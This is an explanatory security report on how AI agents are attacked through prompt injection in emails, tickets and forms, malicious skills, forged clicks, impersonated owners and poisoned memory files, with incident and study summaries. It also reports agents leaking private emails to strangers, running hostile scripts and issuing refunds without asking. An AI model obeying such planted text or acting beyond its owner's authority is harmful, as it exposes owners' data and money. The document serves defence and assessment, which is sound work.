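Cutting the attack success rate to a tenth means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That helps if each attempt takes effort or risks exposure, but it does little against an attacker who can send emails by the thousand.

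But real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the chance of success when attempts resemble each other. If a model responds to an email in nearly the same way each time, sending that email 100 times amounts to little more than one attempt. Differences between agents have a similar effect. Suppose half of all agents are immune to a family of attacks, and each attack on the other half succeeds 2% of the time. The average rate is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen agent succeeds is ½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), or about 43% instead of 63%.

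David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls could also alert the defender early. If the company then blocked the sender, that would prevent the remaining attempts.

The formula gives too low a figure when the attacker learns from failure, because each attempt then makes the next more likely to work. Cato's researchers found the ReLeak flaws with the help of AI agents, which wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next tests. An attacker could do the same with a private subscription to the product, and the target would receive only the finished email. The early failures would appear in the attacker's account and not in the target's logs, so the target would not get the warning that David C hopes for.

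Many companies also use the same product, so an email that works against one may work against most. A vendor's average attack success rate could look low for months, then be very high for every customer at once during the few weeks before a fix. Even one successful attack can have lasting effects if the agent saves the planted instruction in its notes.

For these reasons, the 63% is best read as a warning about scale. An assessor who finds an attack success rate in a system card (the safety report that developers publish with a new model) should check whether it covers one attempt or several, and whether the attacker could adapt between attempts. A 1% success rate after 100 adaptive attempts indicates a much more secure product than a 1% rate for single fixed attacks.

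### Do newer models make this an old problem?

Developers can reply that these figures describe outdated models and that newer ones resist attacks far better. The strongest evidence is Anthropic's August 2026 test of its coding agent, in which all 720 attack attempts failed, compared with a 3.2% success rate in the competition.

But even with zero successes in 720 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 0.4% if the attempts were independent (the usual 95% limit, roughly three divided by the number of attempts). At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about one in three. If attempts within each of the test's 72 scenarios tend to succeed or fail together, it is better to divide by 72, which raises the limit to about 4%, above the competition's average.

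The two tests also differ in their attackers, tasks and software. Anthropic's agent had a separate check on its actions, so some of its resistance to attack may come from the harness rather than the models. Repeating the same contest on new models would give a fairer comparison. Ahmad and colleagues planned quarterly rounds because fixed tests soon become too easy or out of date, and they share successful attacks with the affected models' developers. Gray Swan held further rounds until at least August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Gray Swan has also started a three-week contest, with prizes, against the complete agents that companies sell. This contest should be more useful to an assessor than tests of models alone, because attackers must also get past the harness.

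Sublime Security's tests on the October invoice email suggest that models still vary in how well they resist injected instructions. Some recognised the injection and recommended reporting the message, others repeated the hidden text in their summaries, and some never mentioned it. The models that never mentioned it may not have received it, because software sometimes strips invisible characters from the input. Their results therefore don't show that they would refuse the same request in plain text.

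Attacks probably do succeed less often per attempt against the best new models, which is a good reason to prefer them. How much this helps depends on who can reach the agent and which model it runs. The owner of a self-hosted assistant such as OpenClaw chooses the model, and may choose a cheap one. A purchasing agent with a published email address has to withstand messages from anyone. Even at a success rate of 0.01% per attempt, far lower than Anthropic's test could demonstrate, 1,000 independent attempts would give an attacker about a 10% chance of at least one success. An owner might accept that risk for an agent that drafts replies, but most owners would not accept it for one that can approve an $88,000 invoice on its own.

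## Checking credentials and commands, with workflow automation as the example

An injected instruction can make an agent do only what the agent's credentials allow. When a purchasing agent approves an invoice, the payment system checks that the agent's account has the right to approve payments. It usually can't check where the instruction came from, because the request arrives under the agent's name whether it originated with the finance director or with hidden text in a supplier's email. This is the confused deputy problem, which engineers encountered decades before language models.

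### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept a statistics file in a company directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records.

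One customer learnt the name of the billing file and typed it as the destination for the debugging output. The customer was not allowed to change that file, but the compiler was. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Every check worked as designed. Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when Tymshare added the extra permission. Blocking the billing file by name would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and would gain more. Blocking every other directory would have stopped legitimate uses. The underlying fault arose because the compiler held authority from both the customer and the company and had no way to specify which it was using when it opened a file.

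Tymshare's engineers added a command that let a program choose which of its authorities to use before it acted. If the compiler used the customer's authority, its request to open the billing file would fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and not all permissions concerned files. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and grant the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, and knowing its name would not give them access.

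Each part of the story has a counterpart in an agent.

| At Tymshare | In an agent |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The model and its harness |
| The customer | Anyone whose text reaches the context |
| The permission to write to the company's directory | The agent's token or account |
| The file name the customer typed | A detail in a tool request, such as a payee, a file path or a ticket number |
| The billing file | Any record that the agent may change and the requester may not |
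| The operating system's check | The connected service's check of the agent's token |

The agent is harder to fix than the compiler. Programmers could find each place where the compiler opened a file and decide which authority applied there. An agent's code has no such place, because the model writes each tool request from the whole context. If the model had to name the authority it was using, prompt injection could mislead it. The harness has to select the authority instead, using facts that the model can't alter, such as which account sent the message that started the loop.

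### Tokens, scopes and shared accounts

Most agents reach other services through delegated tokens. For example, the owner logs in to a mail service and approves a list of permissions, called scopes, and the service issues a token to the agent's harness. The agent doesn't need the owner's password, and the owner can cancel the token without changing the password. Many services issue both an access token that soon expires and a refresh token that the software exchanges for new access tokens. The connection can therefore last for months without anyone approving it again.

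A scope usually covers a kind of action rather than a particular task. Permission to send mail covers both a reply to the timber merchant and a message that sends the workshop's order book to a stranger. The Australian Signals Directorate gives two examples of permissions that are too broad: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

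Companies often give workflow software a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Suppose forty employees make requests through one purchasing agent with one service account. In the finance system, all forty act through a single user that has all the access any of them might need. A junior employee who can't open a contract directly may be able to get its contents by asking the agent, and the contract system's log will show only that the agent opened it. If several agents share the account, the company can't cut off one without stopping the others, and an investigator may not be able to tell which one acted.

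Delegated tokens avoid pooling permissions, because each request goes out with the permissions of the employee who made it. They don't help when an outsider's text steers an employee's agent, since the outsider can then use that employee's access.

Some systems check an agent's permissions when it starts and then reuse the result. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a company adds a third-party scheduling component to its customer support agent and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can then call sensitive account functions, because the agent relies on the earlier decision instead of requesting a new one. From there the attacker moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Old decisions are more dangerous when agents are always on, because an agent that started in September may still be acting in December for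 an employee who left in October.

### The purchasing agent, step by step

The Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical purchasing scenario combines these weaknesses. The guidance recommends most of the checks below but lists them separately from the scenario, so the table matches them to the scenario's steps.

| What happens | Check |
|---|---|
| To reduce friction, a company gives its agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts | Before launch, someone lists the agent's tasks and removes every permission they don't require |
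| The company evaluates those permissions only at deployment | A central policy service tests each request as the agent makes it |
| Other agents come to trust the purchasing agent's output | The receiving system compares each approval with the original order |
| An attacker compromises a low-risk tool connected to the agent and inherits the agent's privileges | The tool runs under its own identity and can reach only what its function requires |
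| The attacker sends crafted requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments | The finance system refuses any payment that lacks approval from a person with authority over that amount |
| The logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions, which delays detection | The log records who or what prompted each action, and the agent can't write to it |

Removing the agent's right to approve payments, or requiring a person to approve them, would have prevented the fraudulent payments. Better logs could have exposed the fraud after one payment instead of twenty, but would not have prevented it.

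The policy service would have helped only if it used information that the token didn't contain. If its rule allows the purchasing agent to approve payments, the attacker's request passes no matter how often the service checks it. The guidance also recommends that agents prove their identity cryptographically again before every privileged action. That stops someone who has stolen an old key, but in this scenario the genuine agent makes the request, so the proof would succeed.

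A useful rule has to refer to something the attacker can't produce by talking to the agent. Accountants, for example, match an invoice against an order and a record that the goods arrived before they pay it. An attacker who uses an injected email to make an agent request a payment still can't make a warehouse worker sign for goods. This check fails if the same agent can also create orders, record deliveries and change suppliers' bank details, because one injected instruction could then produce all the matching records. Companies divide these jobs between employees for the same reason, and the guidance recommends dividing them between agents.

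These checks bring back some of the delay the company wanted to remove, but they don't have to slow every task. Searching contracts and drafting orders can't move money, so the company could let the agent do both unsupervised and keep the strict checks for payments and changes to bank details. The company would still need to limit what the agent can read and send when it searches.

### Why workflow platforms are attractive targets

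A workflow platform connects a company's systems so that an event in one leads to an action in another. A new order might create an invoice, update a sales record and send a message to the warehouse. The platform has to act while nobody is logged in, so it stores a credential for each system it connects. An intruder who takes over the platform can use those credentials instead of breaking into each system separately.

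n8n, a popular platform that companies can run on their own servers, shows how much an intruder can gain. It connects to services such as Google Drive, Salesforce and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Maximum Severity “Ni8mare” Bug Lets Hackers Hijack n8n Servers*. In January 2026, researchers at the security company Cyera described a flaw in it with the maximum severity score of 10. An attacker without an account could take over a server through a publicly accessible web form and reach stored keys, tokens and database credentials, as Arctic Wolf's *CVE-2026-21858* explains. Cyera put the number of potentially exposed servers at 100,000, which is a count of possible targets and not of victims. Attackers have exploited a different n8n flaw, which CISA, the US cyber security agency, added to its list of vulnerabilities known to be in use, according to heise's *n8n*.

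#### The theft of Drift's tokens

The most damaging incident covered here began at Salesloft. Its Drift chatbot talks to visitors on companies' websites and passes sales leads to Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. According to The Record, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems.

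According to Google's report on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker used the tokens from at least 8 to 18 August 2025 to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys that might give access to other systems. Companies had left credentials in ordinary business records, such as support cases, so permission to read those records also gave access to the credentials.

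An analyst at Google told CyberScoop that the company knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that they had been affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). The true number is probably between the two, since the larger figure counts possible victims and the smaller one leaves out any company that stayed silent.

The attacker used genuine tokens and so didn't need a flaw in Salesforce. The internet addresses that Larsen and colleagues link to the attack include many exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, so Salesforce evidently accepted Drift's tokens from computers unrelated to Drift. Joshua Wright, a security specialist, calls the spread of legitimate access that attackers can follow from one system to the next "authorization sprawl". Wright, quoted in Krebs on Security (2025), says such attacks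 often go unnoticed because the intruder stays within the access a user already has.

The response also showed how hard it is to cancel access when nobody has a full list of it. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Based on what Salesloft knew at first, customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce seemed safe. But on 28 August, Google reported that the attacker had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August, and it advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. According to Krebs on Security, the stolen tokens included ones for Slack, Microsoft Azure, Amazon's cloud storage and OpenAI. A company that replaced only its Salesforce token on 20 August may have left other stolen tokens usable for another eight days.

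#### Two flaws in ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software that large companies use for IT support and other internal requests. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found two ways to misuse its AI agents. One uses an ordinary flaw that agents make worse, and the other uses a flaw that only agents have.

Costello reported the ordinary authentication flaw on 23 October 2025. AppOmni explains that ServiceNow had added connections that let outside software communicate with its agents, and that these connections used the same secret for every customer. Anyone who had the secret and supplied an employee's email address could act as that employee, without a password or a second login step. On its own, the flaw allowed limited harm. An intruder could send IT support a message in an administrator's name but could not see the reply.

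The flaw became critical because ServiceNow shipped its AI product with an example agent that could create records in any table, including the tables that list users and their roles. Costello showed that an outsider posing as an administrator could have this agent create a new account with full administrator rights. The flaw received a severity score of 9.3, and on 30 October ServiceNow fixed it for most of the customers it hosts, according to The Hacker News (2026). It also removed the example agent. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reported no known exploitation of the flaw as of January 2026. GCVE's public vulnerability record classes the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a category that would also fit Tymshare's compiler.

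The other route needs no stolen secret or false identity. In a test that AppOmni describes, Costello created a user who could file support tickets but not read other people's. This user filed a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent called on a more powerful agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

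These agents ran with the permissions of the person who started the task, which is the usual remedy for an overpowered service account. It failed here because the administrator started the task and the attacker only wrote some of the text. Capabilities would have worked better. If the harness had given the agents access only to the ticket that needed a category, the number of the confidential ticket would have been as useless as the name of the billing file. But someone has to know in advance what a task requires, which is easy for sorting a ticket and hard for an open request such as finding out why deliveries are late.

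ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. Customers can require approval before an agent uses powerful tools. They can also keep agents apart, so that one that sorts tickets can't call on one that edits records. But the software grouped agents together and let them find each other by default, so customers were less protected unless an administrator changed those settings.

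#### Separating ordinary flaws from flaws specific to agents

An assessor can tell the two kinds apart by imagining a conventional program in the model's place. Drift's tokens would have been just as easy to steal, and the n8n server just as easy to take over. But the ServiceNow ticket would have been harmless, because the program would have stored its description without following any instructions in it.

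Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for building agents, had a flaw similar to the one in the ticket example. The Hacker News (2025) reports that researchers at Noma Security could submit instructions through a public sales enquiry form, which an agent could later follow and send out customer data. The flaw received a severity score of 9.4. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September 2025 Salesforce had restricted the web addresses to which its agents could send data. This blocked that route for leaking data but did not change how the model processes text in a form.

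| Case | What failed | Specific to agents? | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | An intruder stole stored tokens | No | Data theft; 22 companies confirmed effects by September 2025 |
| n8n, January 2026 | Outsiders could take over servers through web forms | No | Up to 100,000 servers potentially exposed |
| ServiceNow shared secret, October 2025 | An email address was enough to pose as a user | No, but an agent made it far worse | No known exploitation |
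| ServiceNow tickets | An agent followed a ticket's text with an administrator's access | Yes | Shown in a researcher's test |
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | An agent followed text from a public form | Yes | Found by researchers |

The confirmed theft in this group came from an ordinary flaw, so a company that spends its whole budget on prompt injection filters and doesn't update its workflow platform has its priorities wrong. The record probably understates the flaws specific to agents, though, because an agent that copies one ticket into another leaves an entry that looks like normal work, whereas investigators know how to find evidence of a stolen token used from an unfamiliar network.

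An ordinary software flaw is also easier to fix permanently. An update can remove it, and a company can replace stolen tokens, but a flaw specific to agents may return with each new tool, as it did in Copilot.

### The same failure in personal agents

*Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues, shows how authority can go wrong even in a personal agent, where having one owner should make it simpler. The researchers set up six OpenClaw agents on two Discord servers. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, the twenty researchers chose their own methods, sometimes posing as ordinary contacts and sometimes as the owner. The study looked for examples of failure rather than measuring their frequency, so it shows only that these failures are possible in a working system.

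Its second case study tested whether agents would obey people who did not own them. They mostly did, provided the request did not look harmful. Two agents listed and transferred files and ran commands for a researcher who was not their owner. Another researcher told an agent called Ash that time was short and asked for a table of recent emails in a precise format. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to the researcher. When the researcher asked for the text of messages, Ash supplied nine unrelated emails.

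The third case concerned private details in ordinary email. The researchers invented an owner for an agent called Jarvis and planted emails containing a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical information. Jarvis refused when a non-owner asked directly for the Social Security number. When the non-owner asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis provided it unredacted, disclosing the bank and medical details as well. The model had reacted to the wording of the request. A rule that only the owner may read the mailbox would have blocked both requests.

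The eighth case tested whether the agent Ash could recognise its owner, Chris. A researcher changed their Discord display name to match Chris's. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID was different and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier conversation there and accepted the researcher as Chris. It deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and persona, changed its name and reassigned administrative access.

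Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, though they note that not every messaging service has a reliable one. It would be safer still for the harness to compare the sender's ID with the owner's before the model receives the message, so that an impostor has no chance to persuade the model.

Newer models may well refuse more of these requests, and the agents in the study did refuse some. One declined to arrange a meeting with its owner but disclosed the owner's private email address in its refusal. The owners had also placed the agents among strangers without restricting the agents' tools, which a careful person would avoid. An agent that accepts messages only from its owner's verified account would have resisted all three attacks in the form the researchers used. But such an agent still reads email and web pages, so someone else's text can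 still change a task the owner started, as in the ServiceNow case.

#### Control panels and forged clicks

Other failures let an outsider give commands without having to persuade the model. On 25 January 2026, MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, recorded that a security researcher had found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected services in the configuration file. The researcher could also make the agent use its tools by typing into the chat window, and so gained full control of the container (the closed environment in which the agent ran). Leaving a control panel exposed is an ordinary mistake, but here it gave access to both the credentials and an agent that could use them.

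A week later MITRE recorded a flaw that let a malicious web page change OpenClaw's settings after a single click on a link. The attacker could turn off user confirmation and then run commands on the owner's machine. An approval step gives little protection if the agent, or anyone who controls it, can disable that step. Attackers can also gain access through malicious OpenClaw add-ons.

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, had a similar weakness in how it received commands. It starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but Manifold Security found that it did not check whether a person had made the click. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *AI agent security*, that another browser extension could forge a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default and critical if the user had turned on the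 "Act without asking" mode, in which Claude reads the data silently.

This is close to Hardy's original case, with the other extension as the customer, Claude as the compiler, and the user's mailbox as the billing file. The user must first install a malicious extension, which narrows the risk, but people install extensions for trivial purposes and may reasonably assume that a colour picker can't read their mail. The forged click starts a task that Anthropic built in, so training the model to ignore suspicious text would not address the attack, and Claude's extension has to verify that the click is genuine.

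### Questions about identity, ownership and revocation

An assessor can base most of the necessary questions on these failures. The answers should come from settings, logs and tests, because a policy document may describe controls that nobody has switched on.

- **Whose name appears when the agent acts?** A good log names the agent, the person it acted for, and the message or event that started the task.
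- **How does the agent recognise someone who may give it orders?** The harness should check a verified account. A display name, a familiar tone or a click of unknown origin is not enough.
- **What does the connected service check at the moment of action?** It should consider the particular record, amount or recipient, and it should not rely on a decision made when the agent started.
- **Who is responsible for the agent, and what happens when that person leaves?** Every agent needs a named owner. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a register of approved agents, regular comparison with the agents actually running, and a refusal of access to any that are missing from it.
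- **Can the agent change its own permissions or approval settings?** If it can, an attacker who controls the agent can change them too.
- **Where is every copy of its credentials, and how quickly can the owner cancel them all?** The list has to include refresh tokens and any credentials that a vendor holds. The way to find out is to revoke one agent's access on a quiet day and see what it can still reach.

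The workshop's owner could answer these questions in an afternoon because the agent has only a few connections. A large company may have trouble even listing its agents, especially if employees have connected some without asking.

Common standards would make the answers easier to compare between products. According to Shapira and colleagues, NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity, authorisation and security as its priorities. The announcement identifies areas that need standards, so an assessor can't test a product against it. The Five Eyes guidance is more practical for now because it recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic identity, with keys that it doesn't share. Authorisation is the harder part of NIST's task. In the ServiceNow ticket test, the administrator, the agents and the user who filed the ticket were all who they appeared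 to be, but the confidential ticket still reached someone who had no right to read it.

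## Vetting add-ons and stored memory

An attacker doesn't need to steal a token or forge a click if the owner installs a malicious add-on, such as a plugin or connector. Any program in an add-on runs with the agent's access to files, accounts and the network. The add-on's description and output also enter the model's context, and the model may obey instructions in them as it might obey instructions injected into an email.

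These risks need different defences. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) installed poisoned skills (packaged instructions for a task) on a live OpenClaw agent. Some skills had a harmful instruction in the text the model reads, while others had harmless text and a harmful script. The table shows how often the harm occurred.

| Model | Harmful instruction in the text | Harmful code in a script |
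|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 almost never followed the hostile text but always ran the hostile script, because an agent can run a program without reading it. GPT-5.4 did better with scripts because it sometimes read them first and refused to run them. A more careful model helps against hostile text, but protecting against hostile code requires limiting what the program can access.

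### Skills, plugins and connectors

A skill is a folder containing written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference material. The model loads the full instructions when the skill's short description seems to fit the task (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, *ClawHub Security Signals*, 2026). Because most of a skill is ordinary prose, an antivirus program may not flag instructions to send private files to a stranger.

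A connector links the agent to an outside service. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format in which a server describes its tools in plain language and returns their results. The model reads these descriptions to choose a tool, so a hostile description can influence the agent before it calls any tool. The server's operator can also change a description after the owner has approved it.

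"Plugin" is the loosest of the three terms. It often means code that the harness loads into itself, but OpenAI uses the word for the links between Dots and other apps, and some security companies use it for skills. An assessor should check whether the package contains text for the model, code that runs on the agent's machine, or a link to a server that someone else controls.

Developer tools show how these parts combine. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists a July 2025 attack called CurXecute on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A message in Slack or GitHub could get past Cursor's approval step and run the attacker's code through MCP. In an April 2025 attack, the MCP server itself was malicious and stole the agent's conversations. The theft of Drift's tokens remains the clearest case of real losses through an enterprise connector, although that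 intruder needed no hostile text.

### Malicious skills on OpenClaw's marketplace

ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills. According to *ClawHavoc*, a report from the Chinese security company Antiy CERT, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there in early 2026. The first malicious skill Antiy CERT identified appeared on 27 January, and four days later seven attackers uploaded 386 more.

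The security company Koi then audited all 2,857 skills on the marketplace. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. An OpenClaw agent helped with the work and narrates the report, and a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding.

Skills in the main campaign posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and software updaters. Their professional-looking documentation told users to install another program first. On Macs, that program was Atomic Stealer, which steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram chats and the keys used to log in to other computers. On Windows, it was a trojan that could record keystrokes. The six skills outside this campaign used different methods. Two hid a back door inside working code, and one posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside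 address.

The published totals differ because the researchers counted different things.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | Malicious skills among the 2,857 listed | 341 |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | Malicious packages ever listed, including removed ones | 1,184 |
| Koi's update | 16 February | Malicious skills found as the marketplace grew past 10,700 | 824 |
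| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | Skills that the marketplace's automated review called malicious, among 67,453 | 206 |

Antiy CERT's count of 1,184 predates Koi's count of 824, so the figures don't show growth over time. Two accounts uploaded 1,067 of the packages Antiy CERT counted, so its total is a poor guide to the number of attackers. Koi's count more than doubled in two weeks but fell from about 12% of the marketplace to less than 8%. The automated review that produced the count of 206 also labelled 25,504 skills "suspicious", a category that includes legitimate skills with risky powers.

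MITRE's February investigation examined a poisoned skill that researchers had published as a demonstration, and did not count malicious skills. None of the totals measures the number of victims. Antiy CERT found 60 malicious packages still available, with 14,285 combined downloads, but a download doesn't show that anyone ran the malware.

### What a clean scan is worth

After the February reports, ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal, which combines the results of about seventy antivirus engines, and with an automated review called ClawScan. Koc and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA compared VirusTotal with a static scanner, which looks for dangerous patterns in code and text, and with NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and excessive powers. Of the skills flagged by at least one of the three, 81.9% were flagged by only one. VirusTotal flagged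 72.8% of the skills that the marketplace judged malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace. Only 33 skills were flagged by all five scanners, while 1,629 were flagged by exactly two.

To check the scanners' accuracy, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, had two reviewers label 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results, then resolve their disagreements. Measured against those labels, the best scanner found 61.06% of the skills that needed attention and the worst found 21.67%. These estimates apply to a pool of 276 skills that had not changed since March. The reviewers flagged anything that warranted a closer look, so scanners may do better on outright malware.

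Attackers can also design a skill to pass security scans. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. In one, the attacker put the harmful instructions at the start of a file and added 22 MB of padding after them, because many scanners skip very large files. Another security company had exposed this skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. A clean scan is therefore only weak evidence that a skill is safe, though a warning is still a good reason to reject it.

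### How a saved note becomes an instruction

An outsider can also change an agent's behaviour without getting the owner to install anything. Suppose the furniture workshop's agent can save notes for later sessions:

1. The agent reads the day's email to prepare a summary. One message, apparently from the workshop's accountant, explains that copies of all quotes should now go to a new archive address.
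2. The agent saves this as a useful fact about the business. The summary is accurate, and nothing harmful has happened yet.
3. A week later, the harness loads the notes into a new session. The email is no longer in the context, and the note may not record who sent it.
4. The owner asks the agent to send a customer a quote. The agent does so and also sends a copy to the stranger, as though the owner had made that rule.

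In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested four attacks of this kind on OpenClaw, using emails, chat posts, a forum and marketplace listings. In each trial, the agent encountered the hostile text during a legitimate task, then began a new session with its saved files but no conversation history. Across four models, the attacks succeeded in 372 of 480 trials (77.5%). Two of the attacks added a hidden recipient. When these succeeded in the main tests, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent still completed the owner's task, so the owner would have had little reason to look further. The trials repeated only four scenarios, so they show that well-designed attacks work reliably, but not how often an arbitrary hostile email would succeed.

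According to MITRE, OpenClaw stores web text, the owner's commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates. Ma and colleagues changed this by splitting both the memory and the agent's work into parts. One process reads outside content and records the claims it finds in a low-trust area, but can't act. Another moves a claim into trusted memory only after checking it against the owner's policy and existing trusted entries. The process that acts reads only the policy and trusted memory.

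With this design, 6 of 480 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 458 of the 480 legitimate tasks. The researchers also tried forging evidence of approval and splitting the false claim into innocent-looking pieces, but both attacks failed in all 30 trials. These results are promising, but the same team built the defence and the attacks. The prototype also separates the processes only through their contexts and tool permissions. It lacks operating-system barriers that would hold if the harness failed.

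### The files an OpenClaw agent can rewrite

A false entry can do harm in any file that an OpenClaw agent can edit, not only in its notes. *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) describes the purpose of each file, and the last column of the table gives an example of the possible harm.

| File | Contents | Possible effect of a false entry |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules, including how to use memory and tools | Removes a rule to ask before acting |
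| SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md | Values, name and personality | Makes the agent less cautious |
| USER.md | The owner's profile and preferences | Presents a stranger's address as the owner's |
| MEMORY.md | Learnt facts and habits | Makes an unusual payment look routine |
| TOOLS.md | Notes on particular tools and devices | Directs a tool to the wrong account |
| HEARTBEAT.md | A checklist for scheduled wake-ups | Adds a recurring task that nobody requested |

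Wang and colleagues attacked these files on an agent connected to Gmail, local files and the test mode of Stripe, a payment service. They tried to cause 12 kinds of harm, such as issuing unauthorised refunds or emailing the owner's passport scan. With clean files, the attempts succeeded 24.6% of the time on average. The rate rose to 64.3% when the researchers added false entries to the identity and rules files, and to 74.4% when they planted false memories. Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model, but false memories still raised its rate from 10.0% to 44.2%. In one case, the agent would normally have asked before issuing a batch of refunds. After the researchers planted a memory that such refunds were routine, it issued them without asking.

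The researchers planted the false entries by messaging the agent directly, which a stranger can't do if the agent accepts messages only from its owner. The experiment therefore measures the damage a false entry does once it exists, and Ma and colleagues' results show that an outside email can create one. MITRE describes a more direct method, in which researchers at HiddenLayer used a web page to make OpenClaw run a script. The script added instructions that carried over into later sessions, so the attacker could send new commands from a remote server.

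Locking an agent's memory and identity files also blocks legitimate updates. Wang and colleagues told the agent to be cautious about changing these files and to wait for the owner's approval. The share of false entries it accepted fell from 87.0% to 5.0%, but its acceptance of legitimate updates fell from 100% to 13.2% or less, depending on the model. An owner who answered every approval request would lose fewer legitimate updates, but would have to tell them from false ones.

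### Promptware and persistence

Brodt and colleagues use the word "promptware" for prompts that work like malware, and divide such attacks into seven stages. The attacker gets text into the model's context, overcomes its refusals, finds out what the agent can reach, makes the instructions persist, sets up remote control, spreads to other systems and causes the intended harm. An attack can skip or combine stages. They examined 36 incidents and studies dated from February 2023 to January 2026, and none included more than five stages.

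They report that persistence has become common, but they define it broadly. They count a hostile email that stays in a mailbox until a search retrieves it, so their list includes EchoLeak. Persistence is closer to memory poisoning when the product loads the saved instruction by itself, without a search. Sorting their cases by this distinction gives a different result.

| Period | Cases | Any persistence | Persistence that needs no search |
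|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 12 | 4 |

Persistence of any kind rose from 5 of 12 cases (42%) to 12 of 21 (57%), while the narrower kind barely changed, from 17% to 19%. These numbers are too small to establish a trend. The list also consists of prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so it can't show how common either kind is in criminal attacks.

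The stages are still useful for choosing defences. In an October 2024 demonstration, instructions saved in ChatGPT's memory made it keep fetching new commands from a GitHub page. Filtering incoming text would have helped before ChatGPT saved those instructions, but afterwards the owner would have had to find and remove them.

### Six checks, in order

The owner should first confirm who publishes an add-on and reach it through the publisher's own site. Names and popularity are both unreliable signs of trustworthiness. Koi found 29 malicious skills with names resembling that of ClawHub's official tool. In the demonstration that MITRE examined, researchers exploited flaws in the marketplace's interface to make their skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. Xiong and Zhang also found that 77.86% of ClawHub listings had no stars or comments. Digital signatures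 would make a publisher's identity easier to verify, but ClawHub had only proposed them when Koc and colleagues wrote. Attackers can still break into a verified publisher's systems, as they did with Drift's publisher.

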